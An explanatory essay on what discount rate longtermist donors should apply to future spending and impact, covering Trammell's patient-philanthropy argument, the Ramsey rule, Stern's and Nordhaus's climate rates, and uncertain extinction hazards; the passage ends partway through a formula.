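# What discount rate should longtermist altruists apply to future spending and impact?

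## What the question asks, and what a discount rate contains

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Its supporters argue that far more people may live in the centuries ahead than live now, and that some present choices, especially those that affect human survival, influence whether those people will exist and how their lives will go.

Longtermist altruists have to decide how much weight to give a later benefit relative to an earlier one. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a decision-maker reduces the value of something because it lies in the future. Small differences in the rate compound, so a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today at 3% a year, but about nine-tenths at 0.1%. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves attributes economists' best-known dispute over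 how fast to cut emissions almost entirely to the two sides' different discount rates.

In practice, a donor chooses between giving money away now and investing it to give a larger sum later. In *Investing to Give*, Founders Pledge assessed a fund for its members that would pay out whenever the long-term impact looked highest, whether in five years or in 500. Common practice offers little guidance. In an early survey of the considerations, *When should an effective altruist donate?*, William MacAskill (2019) observed that people think it normal for a university to hold on to its endowment and for a student to spend four years preparing for a career, but odd for an individual donor to hold money back. He suspected that this pattern reflected some bias.

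### The questions behind the rate

Michael Aird's *Crucial questions about optimal timing of work and donations* (August 2020) lists the questions about timing on which longtermists disagree. He wrote it for Convergence Analysis, a research group that was compiling a larger collection of open questions in longtermist strategy. Aird asks how leverage over the future will change, how well people can "punt to the future" (pass resources on to later decision-makers), which direct actions have compounding effects, and how steeply returns diminish when a lot of work happens at once. The answers supply most of the components of a discount rate, although no question on the list is worded as "what discount rate?".

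| Part | What it measures | Where Aird's list bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate (r) | The yearly return on invested money after inflation | Long-term growth of financial investments |
| Fund-loss risk (k) | The chance per year that someone seizes the fund (expropriation) or turns it to aims the donor would reject (value drift) | Expropriation; whether successors would act in ways the donor endorses |
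| Opportunity decline (c) | The yearly rate at which the good bought by one dollar falls; negative if opportunities improve | Knowledge, neglectedness, windows of opportunity, leverage over the future |
| Elasticity (η) | How fast the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises; at η = 1 a doubling of spending halves it | Diminishing returns within a period |
| Extinction hazard (h) | The chance per year that humanity ends, so that later benefits never occur | Only a related topic |
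| Pure time preference (ρ) | The yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later | No question |

The bottom two rows are thin because the wider project at Convergence Analysis left out ρ and put the level of existential risk under a separate heading. It left out ρ because it took longtermism as its starting point and mostly set moral questions aside.

Fund-loss risk is easy to count twice, because ordinary investors also face expropriation and the market pays them for bearing it through a higher return. Aird reports the economist Philip Trammell's conclusion that expropriation weakens the case for long-term investing only if the danger grows with the size of the fund. If r already reflects the risk of seizure that every investor faces, k should include only the extra risk to this particular fund. Similarly, k should include value drift only when the donor would distrust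 the change. MacAskill, for example, would defer to his future self's values if they came from careful reflection and argument, but would distrust a change that happened to suit a rising income. A donor can guard against such drift by writing strict rules into a foundation's constitution, but those rules make it harder for the trustees to act on what they learn later.

Opportunity decline (c) is the least tidy part because some factors raise it and others lower it. Better knowledge lowers c. The relevant learning is the kind that happens whether or not the donor spends, since a donor who wants to fund research has a reason to pay for it early. Falling neglectedness raises c because as more donors arrive, they take the best opportunities first. MacAskill's example is smallpox, which health agencies eradicated for $1.6 billion in today's money, or roughly $27 for each life saved. Polio and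 measles have been harder and more expensive to tackle. Windows of opportunity can raise or lower c. Nobody can prevent a catastrophe after it has happened, but the rules for governing space may be easier to influence once people are closer to settling it.

Leverage over the future includes all of these. It is how much a unit of money or work spent at a given time can change the long run. MacAskill, quoted by Aird, compares the leverage of two dates by considering whether one would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at one date or the other, provided the recipient spends it on direct work instead of investing it.

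All of this applies to careers as much as to donations. A researcher can work on a problem today, build skills for a decade, or recruit others who will do the work later. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI research agenda* (2019), to which Aird refers readers for discounting itself, adds that a donor who wants to act sooner can borrow money, but skill is much harder to borrow.

### One rate for impact, another for spending

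The Global Priorities Institute distinguishes two discount rates that an altruist needs, one for deciding when to use resources and another for comparing payoffs that arrive at different dates.

Discount rate on impact = ρ + h

This rate applies to welfare itself. It combines ρ, which discounts welfare merely for coming later, with h, which discounts it for the chance that nobody will be there to receive it. Whether ρ should differ from zero is an ethical question, but h can be justified without assuming that later welfare matters less. Growiec and Prettner (2025) model both extinction and individual death. They find that the discount rate must include extinction risk, whereas people can partly or fully offset the risk of their own death by having children.

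Discount rate on spending = ρ + h + k + c

This rate applies to a future dollar, which could be lost before anyone spends it or be spent on the wrong purpose. What it buys depends on the opportunities available in the year it is spent.

The discount rates for money and for welfare can differ widely, because a dollar can lose value while welfare loses none. MacAskill cites an estimate of $3,500 to save a life by distributing bednets against malaria. If that cost rises by 2% a year as the cheapest cases run out, it will double in about 35 years, and a dollar will then do half as much to save lives as it does today. A life saved in year 35 will still matter as much as a life saved now. A donor who discounts the dollar by 2% a year is accounting for rising prices and can still hold that future people count in full.

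### When waiting wins

Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, put the comparison simply for a donor who expects to learn nothing by waiting: does the interest rate exceed the rate at which doing a unit of good grows more costly? Adding the risks to the fund and to humanity gives the full break-even rule. Waiting wins for as long as r is greater than ρ + h + k + c. If every part holds steady, waiting t years multiplies the expected impact of a dollar by

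e^((r − ρ − h − k − c) × t)

A donor with no pure time preference (ρ = 0) might face an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, a fund-loss risk of 0.5% a year and an investment return of 5%. Over ten years the investment grows by a factor of 1.65, and the two risks reduce that by about 6% in expectation. Whether waiting is better then depends on c, the annual rate at which the good a dollar buys declines. If c is 2%, the discount rate on spending is 2.6%, and waiting ten years multiplies expected impact by about 1.27. If c is 8%, the discount rate is 8.6% and the multiplier is about 0.70, so waiting loses about 30% of the good the money could have done. Waiting and spending now are equally good at c = 4.4%. Over fifty years, the multipliers for c = 2% and c = 8% are about 3.3 and 0.17.

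In this example a donor could double both risks and change little. MacAskill similarly thought that investment returns might be the least important part of the calculation, even though they get the most attention. Over thirty years, a 5% return multiplies a donation by 4.3 and a 7% return by about 7.5. He compared this with the difference between the cost of saving a life with bednets and the roughly $7 million that the US government spends at the margin to save one, which is a factor of 2,000. A donor who discovers a gap of that size while waiting gains far more than any index fund could return. MacAskill did not claim to know how likely such discoveries are, and he offered only a rough scoring sheet, not a quantitative model.

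A common objection to the whole comparison is that gifts earn returns too. Studies of cash transfers and iron roofs for poor households have found yearly returns of 7% to 48%, well above the stock market. MacAskill answers that these returns do not compound as the donor's fund does. Recipients spend or invest the proceeds as they choose, the benefits spread through the economy, and eventually the benefits grow only as fast as the world economy, whose growth he put at about 2.25% a year. A later gift sets off a similar chain. The returns therefore raise the value of giving at any date without favouring an early one, unless they are shrinking over time, in which case that decline belongs in c. He allows an exception for charities that raise more from donors with similar aims than they spend, because that money does come back to the cause.

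Assuming a steady c also leaves out the value of choosing when to give. MacAskill imagines a donor whose best current option is worth 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that an option worth 2 appears, and if none does, the existing option loses a fifth of its value. Opportunities are getting worse on average. Yet a donor who waits up to seven years has a 52% chance of getting the better option, which is worth 1.04 in expectation. That beats giving now, even without counting interest or the good the donor could still do if no better option appeared. The break-even rule compares two fixed dates, so it understates the value of waiting when a donor can watch for opportunities and act quickly.

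The rule also describes a donor too small to affect the price of doing good. η matters for a funder who dominates a field, because saving everything for one year would drive down the value of its own later grants. Such a funder does better to spread its spending over time, so it has to decide how fast to spend. Michael Dickens (2020) models a sole funder of this kind in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*. If D is the funder's discount rate on spending, the best share of the fund to spend each year is (rη − r + D) / η. At η = 1 this equals D, so the donor in the example would spend 2.6% of the fund a year when c is 2%, and 8.6% when c is 8%. At η = 2 the shares are 3.8% and 6.8%.

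### The Ramsey rule

Economists connect interest rates to discounting through an equation that they trace to Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on how much a nation should save. (Ramsey did not write it down there in this form, as Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, point out.)

r = ρ + ηg

The new symbol, g, is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The elasticity η now applies to people's consumption and measures how fast the welfare from an extra dollar falls as they grow richer. Suppose a society gives up a dollar of consumption today and invests it. A year later it has the dollar plus a return of r. People are by then richer by a proportion g, so each extra dollar adds less to their welfare, by a proportion of about ηg. If the society also has a pure time preference, it discounts that welfare by a further ρ. The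 investment breaks even when the return makes up for both reductions.

According to Greaves's survey, a 2005 French government report set ρ at zero, η at 2 and g at 2%. These values give a 4% discount rate on consumption, even though setting ρ at zero gives future welfare the same weight as present welfare.

For a donor whose money simply adds to ordinary people's consumption, ηg is the opportunity decline c. In practice the two match only loosely, because the standard framework treats everyone alive at a given time as equally rich, whereas donors look for the poorest. MacAskill notes that real income per head in countries such as Niger and Liberia had not risen since 1980. With g near zero, donors there have no growth-based reason to give sooner. The link between ηg and c is weaker still for work that lowers the risk of extinction, and the Global Priorities Institute suggests that such payoffs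 need some other basis for discounting. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, argues that growth-based discounting uses time as a proxy for rising wealth, and that time is a poor proxy over horizons as long and uncertain as those of climate change.

The Ramsey rule describes a market rate exactly only under ideal conditions, but it suggests that the rate partly reflects how impatient ordinary savers are. A patient philanthropist, whose ρ is lower than theirs, can earn a return that includes compensation for impatience the philanthropist does not feel. Trammell bases his case for giving later on this difference in patience.

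Many writers use the letter δ, but they mean different things by it. Greaves uses it for pure time preference, written here as ρ. In the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, δ is only the risk of extinction, as Beard and Kaczmarek note, so it corresponds to h. Dickens rejects pure time preference and uses δ for extinction, expropriation, value drift and changing opportunities together, or h + k + c. Confusing these definitions can greatly change how much a funder spends. A funder who put Stern's 0.1% into Dickens's formula as δ, with η = 1, would pay out 0.1% of the fund each year, whereas the first donor in the example above should pay out 2.6%.

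## The view that only extinction risk justifies discounting future welfare

Longtermists usually set pure time preference (ρ) at zero and discount future welfare only for the extinction hazard (h). Frank Ramsey took the same view of ρ in the 1928 paper from which the Ramsey rule comes. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that this was his settled opinion. Elsewhere he wrote that he applied perspective to time as well as to space, and that the present value of everything eventually dying was almost nothing.

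### Why a later date should not count

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, imagine a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years, with no other consequences. They think we should clearly save the two. Anyone whose ρ is above about 0.8% a year has to save the one, because the discount more than halves the weight of the later victims over the intervening 90 years.

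Discount rates that look small in ordinary economic work have enormous effects over the periods that concern longtermists. At 1% a year, one life now counts as much as about 145 lives 500 years from now. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), points out that at this rate, damage that starts in 500 years and lasts a billion years counts as less bad than one year of the same damage today.

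The basic argument against such weights is impartiality. Curing a headache does the same good in any year, if the sufferer and the circumstances are the same. Greaves adds an argument from cases in which the same person could live at different times. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and everyone else's welfare would be the same either way. The later life is better for her and worse for nobody, yet a positive ρ can rank it lower.

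A positive ρ also causes problems when people evaluate the past. If it applies to the past as well as the future, a death 500 years ago was far worse than the same death today, which seems absurd. If it applies only to the future, people can foresee regretting their choices. In Greaves's example, Ben discounts his future enjoyment by 60% a day but counts past and present enjoyment equally. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he thinks he chose wrongly, although he has learned nothing new. Greaves considers such regret less serious than making a plan one knows one will try to reverse.

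None of these arguments is a reason not to discount for h. The Stern Review therefore accepted the case for ρ = 0 and discounted future welfare only for a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from causes other than climate change, which is roughly a 10% chance of extinction in a century. Beard and Kaczmarek note that if the risk were this high today, a person would be more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

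### How Stern, Nordhaus and the British Treasury built their rates

Stern's total rate for money was about 1.4%, because he added growth of 1.3% a year multiplied by an elasticity (η) of 1. The economist William Nordhaus, who favoured a slower start to cutting emissions, used a much higher rate. Greaves reports Nordhaus's 2008 inputs as a ρ of 1%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, which give a rate of 5%. The British Treasury breaks down its own rate in the Green Book, its guidance on appraising public projects. The table shows the figures from the February 2026 supplement, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026).

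| | ρ | Allowance for catastrophe | η × growth | Total | Value now of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0 | 0.1% | 1 × 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1% | None | 2 × 2% | 5% | $7,600 |
| HM Treasury, February 2026 | 0.5% | 1% | 1 × 2% | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% after 75 years | $51,000 |

Half a percentage point more on Nordhaus's rate, making it 5.5%, would reduce the last figure in his row to about $4,700.

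Despite its fame, pure time preference accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates. The other 2.7 come from growth and η. If Nordhaus had replaced his 1% rate of pure time preference with Stern's 0.1% and kept everything else, he would still have valued the damage at only about $18,000. Pure time preference matters much more for work that prevents extinction, because rising incomes are a poor reason to discount its benefits. A life in 500 years counts for about 0.61 of a present life at 0.1% and 0.007 at 1%.

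The Treasury's 1.5% rate for health comes closest to a discount rate on impact (ρ + h). It leaves out the growth term because an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer. With the scheduled reductions for later years, a year of life a century from now counts for about 28% of one today. For projects lasting more than 50 years, the February guidance also asked officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference, citing Stern's ethical argument.

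HM Treasury intended its 1% allowance to cover disruption from events such as natural disasters, plus a small premium for economic risk. Reading it as an estimate of h would be a mistake, since as an extinction hazard it would imply a 63% chance of extinction within a century. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the independent review that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) found that the allowance mixed existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts.

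Freeman and Groom recommended keeping the 1% but treating it only as a premium for projects whose benefits are largest when the economy does well. Projects that help most in a disaster, such as pandemic preparedness, would get a lower rate of 1.5%. They also subtracted half a point from the basic rate for the chance of a rare economic disaster, since people who survive one in poverty have more use for whatever an earlier generation saved. Extinction risk raises the rate instead, because nobody would be left to use those savings.

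The Treasury has since lowered its headline rate to 3%. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The review had also proposed that officials keep ρ at 0.5%, drop the extra test at zero, and instead report the undiscounted benefits of projects that span generations.

### Rates inferred from behaviour

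Nordhaus objected that economists can observe the return on capital, and he cited figures of around 6%. Even if the true return were 4%, matching it under Stern's growth assumptions would require a ρ of 2.7%, or an η of 3 if ρ stayed at 0.1%. The economist Martin Weitzman accused Stern of paternalism for disregarding the impatience people show in their own saving and investing.

An η of 3 has awkward consequences too. Stern and Taylor, in a reply quoted by Beard and Kaczmarek, calculated that it would justify taking money from a rich person to give to someone with a fifth as much, even if more than 99% of it were lost in the transfer. Few people who defend high discount rates support redistribution on that scale.

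Market rates are also weak evidence about what people think they owe to others. Savers mostly trade off their own present against their own future, whereas a policy for the next century trades off some people's welfare against other people's. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) cites one survey in which people who were more impatient about their own affairs were less inclined to discount public benefits, and another that found no relationship. Greaves notes that even if today's voters did want to discount later generations, this would leave open whether a government should act only as the voters' agent or also as a trustee for people not yet born.

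Nordhaus's stronger argument is about opportunity cost. If one project returns 2% and another returns 5%, the second leaves future people better off, however much the donor cares about them. Greaves accepts this, but observes that it only tells us which investment to make, not whether to invest or consume. A donor can therefore set ρ at zero and still turn down a project because market investments return more.

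### The charge that zero demands extreme saving

The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible assumptions, a society with ρ = 0 should save more than two-thirds of its income. A simple model shows where a number of that size comes from. If a society lives off wealth that earns a steady return r, and faces no extinction hazard, the best share of income to save is

(r − ρ) / (ηr)

With ρ = 0, the optimal savings rate is 1/η, or 67% when η is 1.5. Such a large sacrifice seems even stranger because the beneficiaries will be richer than the people who make it.

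Raising ρ is not an especially good way to lower the ideal saving rate. At a 5% return, a ρ of 1% lowers it from 67% only to 53%. Keeping ρ at zero and raising η from 1.5 to 2 lowers it to 50%. Greaves reports that several economists conclude from this that Arrow's assumptions undervalued the needs of poorer generations. Others point out that technical progress also lowers the ideal saving rate, since later people will be better off even if no one saves for them.

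One can also reply to Arrow that a person can think welfare in 2500 matters as much as welfare today without accepting a duty to maximise the total, just as parents may favour their own children without believing that other children's pain is less bad. Arrow's objection is therefore mainly to a very demanding view of duty. It has little force against donors who have already decided how much to give and only want to know where it will do the most good.

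A more technical objection is that, without discounting, the sum of welfare over an infinite future may not be finite, in which case it cannot rank futures. The economist Partha Dasgupta answers that any positive discount rate, however tiny, solves the problem. Greaves finds this answer perhaps the most powerful in practice. A constant extinction risk would also solve the problem, even with ρ at zero.

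### Duties that weaken with distance

Lloyd defends pure time preference as a claim about duty. In his example, a woman trapped for life in a bunker can disarm one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other 6,000 in seventy years. Many people he has asked think she should disarm the first. A ρ of just under 0.3% a year is enough to produce that answer. Lloyd calls his view "Robust Temporalism". It holds that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, and sometimes requires saving the smaller number.

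Critics reply that a date of birth is as arbitrary as race or sex. Lloyd compares nearness in time to the relationships that most people think create special obligations, such as those with family, friends and fellow citizens. He also denies that people merely fail to picture the later victims, since one can stipulate that the two towns are almost identical.

The survey evidence is mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution would be equally bad next year or 100 years from now. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save a century from now to match 100 saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Lloyd reads the first result as a judgement about how bad the deaths are, which leaves room for stronger duties to people nearby. Frederick doubted some of the answers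 that favoured discounting, because the question may suggest to people that they ought to discount, and because they may not trust a promise about the next century.

Even if Lloyd is right, his view is less of a problem for longtermism than a constant ρ would be. He argues that discounting is plausible only if the weight on future people levels off above zero. If it levelled off at a tenth, a benefit to eleven people in the remote future would outweigh the same benefit to one person now. With a constant ρ of 1%, the weight keeps falling toward zero, so a benefit to any fixed number of people would count for less than the same benefit to one person now if they lived far enough in the future.

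Andreas Mogensen offers an argument for discounting based on kinship. The next generation is collectively our children, and each later generation is more distantly related to us. Beard and Kaczmarek report his qualification that the relevant distance is in the family tree. Kinship therefore gives an individual donor no reason to favour a stranger born in 2050 over one born in 2250. It might give a government or global body some reason to discount, if such bodies may favour their own descendants as parents do.

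### What experts think

Economists disagree about ρ more than philosophers do. Drupp and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero and the median was 0.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 1.1%. Ord writes that philosophers almost unanimously reject a positive rate. Lloyd quotes this claim but disagrees with it.

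Britain's 2026 review changed the numbers very little. Freeman and Groom surveyed a wide range of stakeholders and consulted academic experts, judged that ρ should be either 0 or 0.5%, and kept 0.5%. They conceded that good evidence on what the public wants is scarce. *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting*, a submission from the policy research centre CETEx, urged the Treasury to choose zero on moral grounds. Even a rate of 0.5% makes one life now worth about twelve in 500 years.

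### Why an uncertain hazard gives a falling rate

People who discount only for extinction risk can still disagree about how much the far future counts. *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that longtermists agree in principle to discount for the chance that future people never exist, but seldom do so when they describe how large the future could be. A constant annual risk of extinction would drastically shrink their estimates. At 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000.

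Nobody knows the hazard, however, and the uncertainty itself changes the answer. Suppose a donor gives even odds to a hazard of 1% a year and a hazard of 0.01%. The chance that humanity survives for t years is the average of the two survival chances:

S(t) = ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.0001t)

The average yearly rate over that period is −ln S(t) / t, which is about 0.39% over 100 years and 0.08% over 1,000 years. Using the midpoint of the two hazards, about 0.5%, would put the chance of surviving 1,000 years at 0.6% instead of the correct 45%.

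The rate falls over time because the longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that the hazard was low all along. If humanity is still here in 100 years, the probability that it was facing the higher hazard drops from 50% to about 27%. After 500 years it is below 1%. Almost all of the distant future that a donor can hope to influence lies in the safer world, so the lower hazard determines how much that future counts. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* used this reasoning, which goes back to a paper by Weitzman, to argue that even a 50% chance of reaching a lastingly safe state gives civilisation a very long life expectancy.

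Weitzman's original argument was about interest rates, and it set off a long dispute. Christian Gollier showed that averaging a project's future values, instead of its present values, makes the rate rise over time. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion holds, but not on why. The dispute does not arise for extinction, because the expected value of a later benefit is its value multiplied by the chance that someone survives to enjoy it. This kind of falling rate also does not lead a donor to reverse earlier plans without a reason, because surviving to a later date does not change the relative odds of reaching any two dates after that.

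One could treat disagreement about ρ in the same way. A donor who gives even odds to ρ = 0 and ρ = 1% would count a life in 500 years as about half a present life. This is more controversial because it averages over moral views. Greaves knows of no detailed treatment of it in the discounting literature.

### When donors can change the hazard

A discount rate should include only the background risk that a decision does not affect. Beard and Kaczmarek make this point about Stern's 0.1%. They argue that if an action changes the chance of extinction, its harm or benefit is all the welfare that humanity would lose, and one has to count this directly.

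The benefit of reducing extinction risk this year depends on the risk in later years. If the annual risk is a constant h, humanity can expect to last about 1/h more years, so cutting this year's risk by a small amount x gains about x/h expected years. Lowering the risk by one in 10,000 gains a tenth of a year if h is 0.1%, but only a hundredth of a year if h is 1%, because humanity would then probably fall to a later danger sooner. The philosopher David Thorstad has used this relation to challenge longtermists who think that existential risk is very high, since a high risk that persists lowers the value of each small absolute reduction. Halving this year's risk, however, gains half a year whatever h is.

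The difference can greatly change the estimated cost of saving a life. Greaves and colleagues discuss a $20 billion asteroid defence system that would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century. They assume a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion people in each century, which makes 100 trillion expected future people. On those figures, the system would save 50 million lives in expectation, which they estimate would cost $400 each. If Stern's 0.1% annual extinction risk continued forever, the expected future would contain only about 100 billion people, and the cost would rise to $400,000 a life.

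Thorstad's argument has much less force if the danger is temporary. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay written in reply to him, separates risks that build up for as long as humanity is exposed to them, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, from risks tied to a single transition, such as the arrival of artificial superintelligence, which might kill everyone but might pose little further danger if humanity survives the transition. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year for 50 years and 0.01% after that. Humanity can then expect to last about 6,100 more years, instead of 100 if the hazard stayed at 1%, and a small cut in this year's risk is worth some 60 times as much. The longtermist case for reducing risk depends heavily on the hazard falling, and a high present risk is not evidence that it will.

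### Choices that come out the same at any rate

Some decisions do not require an answer to any of this. Ord noticed that pure time preference cancelled out of a model by the economist Charles Jones, who was weighing the economic gains from advanced AI against the risk of extinction. Ord then generalised the result. Let V be the value of the whole future, discounted in any way that gives a finite total. A risky technology has a probability s of leaving humanity alive and multiplying everyone's welfare at every later date by k. Otherwise humanity dies out at once. The gamble is worth s × k × V and the status quo is worth V, so they are equally good when

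s = 1/k

The discount rate changes V but not the boundary. The boundary also doesn't depend on the size of the future population, or on later extinction risk if the choice leaves that risk unchanged. A technology that made life twice as good would be worth up to a 50% chance of extinction, and one that made life ten times as good would be worth up to a 90% chance. Ord finds the second implication disconcerting. He adds that the only alternative considered here is never having the technology, when people could also develop it more slowly and carefully.

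The discount rate matters again when delay is an option. Suppose a technology would double welfare permanently, with a 90% chance of survival if people develop it now and 91% if they wait ten years. Waiting gives up ten years of higher welfare for a slightly better chance of survival, so it is better only if the discount rate on impact is below about 0.25% a year. Someone using Stern's 0.1% would wait, while someone using the Treasury's 1.5% for health would develop the technology now.

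## The view that patient donors should invest and give later

Philip Trammell argues that patient donors should give later because they have zero pure time preference (ρ = 0), while the impatience of ordinary investors raises the return on investment.

### What impatience adds to the interest rate

Trammell illustrated the argument in 2018 with an interest rate of 7%. If investors cared equally about their welfare in every year, they would keep moving money between years until a unit of welfare cost 7% more next year than this year. If they instead discount next year's welfare by 2%, they stop saving sooner, at the point where the cost of welfare is rising by only 5% a year. A donor who values welfare equally in both years can then do about 2% more good by investing at 7% and giving next year than by giving today.

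A fund that gains 2% a year grows by a factor of about 7.2 over a century. Trammell tentatively estimates a 0.5% yearly risk of seizure or value drift, which would reduce that factor to about 4.4.

Trammell gave another illustration in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A hundred-year lease on a piece of land costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so the right to the land from year 100 onwards costs only about 10%. If rents grow steadily, this price implies that investors discount future rents at a rate about 2.3 percentage points above the growth rate of rents. If the elasticity (η) is 1 and rents keep pace with consumption, the whole gap equals ρ under the Ramsey rule, although some of it is probably compensation for risk.

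The cost of helping a particular group can rise faster than the interest rate for a time. Some donors believe this about the global poor, whose incomes have grown quickly in many countries. Trammell replies that this cannot last, because a donor can always give money to ordinary investors to spend on themselves. In his example, the cost of producing welfare this way rises 5% a year. The best option can never cost more than this fallback, so over a long enough period its cost cannot rise faster than 5% a year on average.

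Trammell calculated how long this might take in a bad case, where poverty has disappeared and the donor can help only the rich. If incomes grow by 2% a year and the fund by 4.4%, then after 279 years investors are about 250 times richer and the fund is 165,000 times larger. By his calculation, giving the fund to those investors would then create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. Trammell does not recommend such a gift and uses it only to set a limit on the wait. The calculation also assumes that extra money always increases the welfare of the very rich, and that benefits to badly off people carry no extra moral weight.

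Taken literally, the argument implies that a donor should invest forever and never give. Trammell answers that the advantage of waiting will end at some point. Someone may be about to seize the fund, the world may run short of profitable investments, or the fund may grow so large that its spending uses up the best opportunities to give.

It is hard to establish whether ordinary investors are impatient. A reader of the 2018 essay pointed out that financial advisers ask clients about their tolerance for risk and never about time preference. Trammell thought that advisers learn about time preference indirectly, for example by asking how much a client wants to have by age 65. But he said this was the most likely way for his argument to fail, since people may discount later payoffs because those payoffs are less certain rather than because they are impatient.

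Dickens (2021), in *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, tried to infer the discount rate of typical investors from returns and economic growth in 16 countries since 1870. The median was 2.2% if η is 1, and slightly below zero if η is 2. The theory behind the calculation also predicts that consumption and investment returns rise and fall together, but their correlation was only 0.14. He concluded that further work on these methods would not produce a reliable figure. If investors' discount rate ρ is 1% instead of 2%, the gain from waiting a century falls from a factor of 4.4 to about 1.6. At 0.5%, the risk to the fund cancels the gain.

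But the argument can hold without strict impatience. Dickens notes that ordinary investors discount for their own deaths, which matter much less to a donor whose fund can outlive them. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that people caring less about their descendants than about themselves may matter even more than impatience within a single life. Over several generations, this would keep returns high in the same way.

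### Risks that the return already covers

The market compensates investors for extinction risk, as it does for expropriation risk. If everyone knows that humanity has a 1% chance of extinction each year, a dollar next year is worth about 1% less to everyone, so lenders ask for about one percentage point more interest. For a donor who shares the market's beliefs, this higher return (r) offsets the 1% lost each year to the extinction hazard (h).

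Once these shared risks cancel out, and if the donor's opportunities become more expensive at the same rate as welfare in general, the yearly gain from waiting is simply

investors' ρ − donor's ρ − k

where k covers only the dangers specific to the donor's fund. In the example this is 2% − 0 − 0.5%, or 1.5% a year. A higher stock-market return does not enlarge the gain unless impatience is the reason for it.

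Interest rates compensate investors only for dangers that investors recognise. Trammell thinks that rates did not rise much during the Cuban missile crisis because people did not know how dangerous it was. Wiblin doubted that rates would have jumped even if people had known, since they could not usefully spend a fortune in a week. If a donor believes that h is 1% but other investors act as if it were zero, the donor gets no extra return for bearing that risk.

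Trammell also distinguishes a risk from the opportunity to reduce it. A 1% yearly risk that nobody could reduce would barely change the best time to give. He suggests that people feel such a risk calls for urgent spending because they assume spending now could lower it.

### How much to spend each year

So far the donor has been too small to affect the value of further giving. For a sole funder, the spending rule from *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* applies instead. Let δ stand for ρ + h + k, and suppose that a given amount of spending does the same good in any year, so that opportunity decline (c) is zero. The best share of the fund to spend each year is then

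(δ + (η − 1)r) / η

The formula comes from requiring that the last dollar spent each year do the same expected good. A dollar held back for a year grows by r but loses δ of its expected value. Waiting and spending are equally good only if the value of an extra dollar falls by r − δ a year, which happens when yearly spending grows at (r − δ)/η. The fund grows at r minus the share spent each year, which matches the growth of spending only at the share the formula gives.

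The η here describes returns to the fund's own spending and can differ greatly from the η for people's consumption in the Ramsey rule. The table shows the best yearly share when r is 5%.

| η | δ = 0.5% | δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No best plan | 15% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.75% | 7.5% |

At η = 0.5, a best plan exists only if δ is above 2.5%. Postponing the whole spending plan by a year makes every payment 5% larger, which raises the good done by about 2.5%. If δ is smaller than that gain, delaying another year always does more good.

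Trammell recommends the η = 1 version as a rule of thumb for ordinary times. In 2020 he roughly estimated that effective altruists were spending about 5% of their combined assets each year. Under the rule, that rate would be right if δ were 5%, a value he considered a little high. He counted what donors could borrow against their future donations as part of their assets, so a young donor with few savings but a large pledge could follow the rule while giving more than 5% of their savings.

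Trammell also argued that uncertainty about returns is a reason to wait. A fund with even odds of earning 0% or 10% a year for a century will grow about 6,900-fold on average, while one that earns a certain 5% will grow about 130-fold. Howie Lempel, one of his interviewers, asked whether an extra dollar would do less good in the cases where the fund had grown enormous, and Trammell agreed that it would. At η = 1 this effect cancels the benefit, so uncertain returns give a sole funder no extra reason to wait.

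### When other donors are less patient

Most causes have several funders, who may disagree about when to spend. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models donors with different rates of time preference who fund the same public good, which benefits everyone no matter who pays for it. In the simplest settings, the impatient donors pay for everything at first while the patient donors only invest, and later the patient donors pay for everything.

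The division is so sharp because a donor is content to spend in two years only if the last dollar seems equally valuable in both, and donors with different discount rates cannot both judge the same pattern of total spending that way. The patient donor thinks too much is being spent early and holds back, while the impatient donor expects someone else to cover the later years and so spends even faster.

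Suppose η is 1, and the donors' total discount rates are 2.5% and 0.5% a year. If both commit to a plan at the outset, the patient donor takes over after

ln(1 + 5F) / 0.025 years

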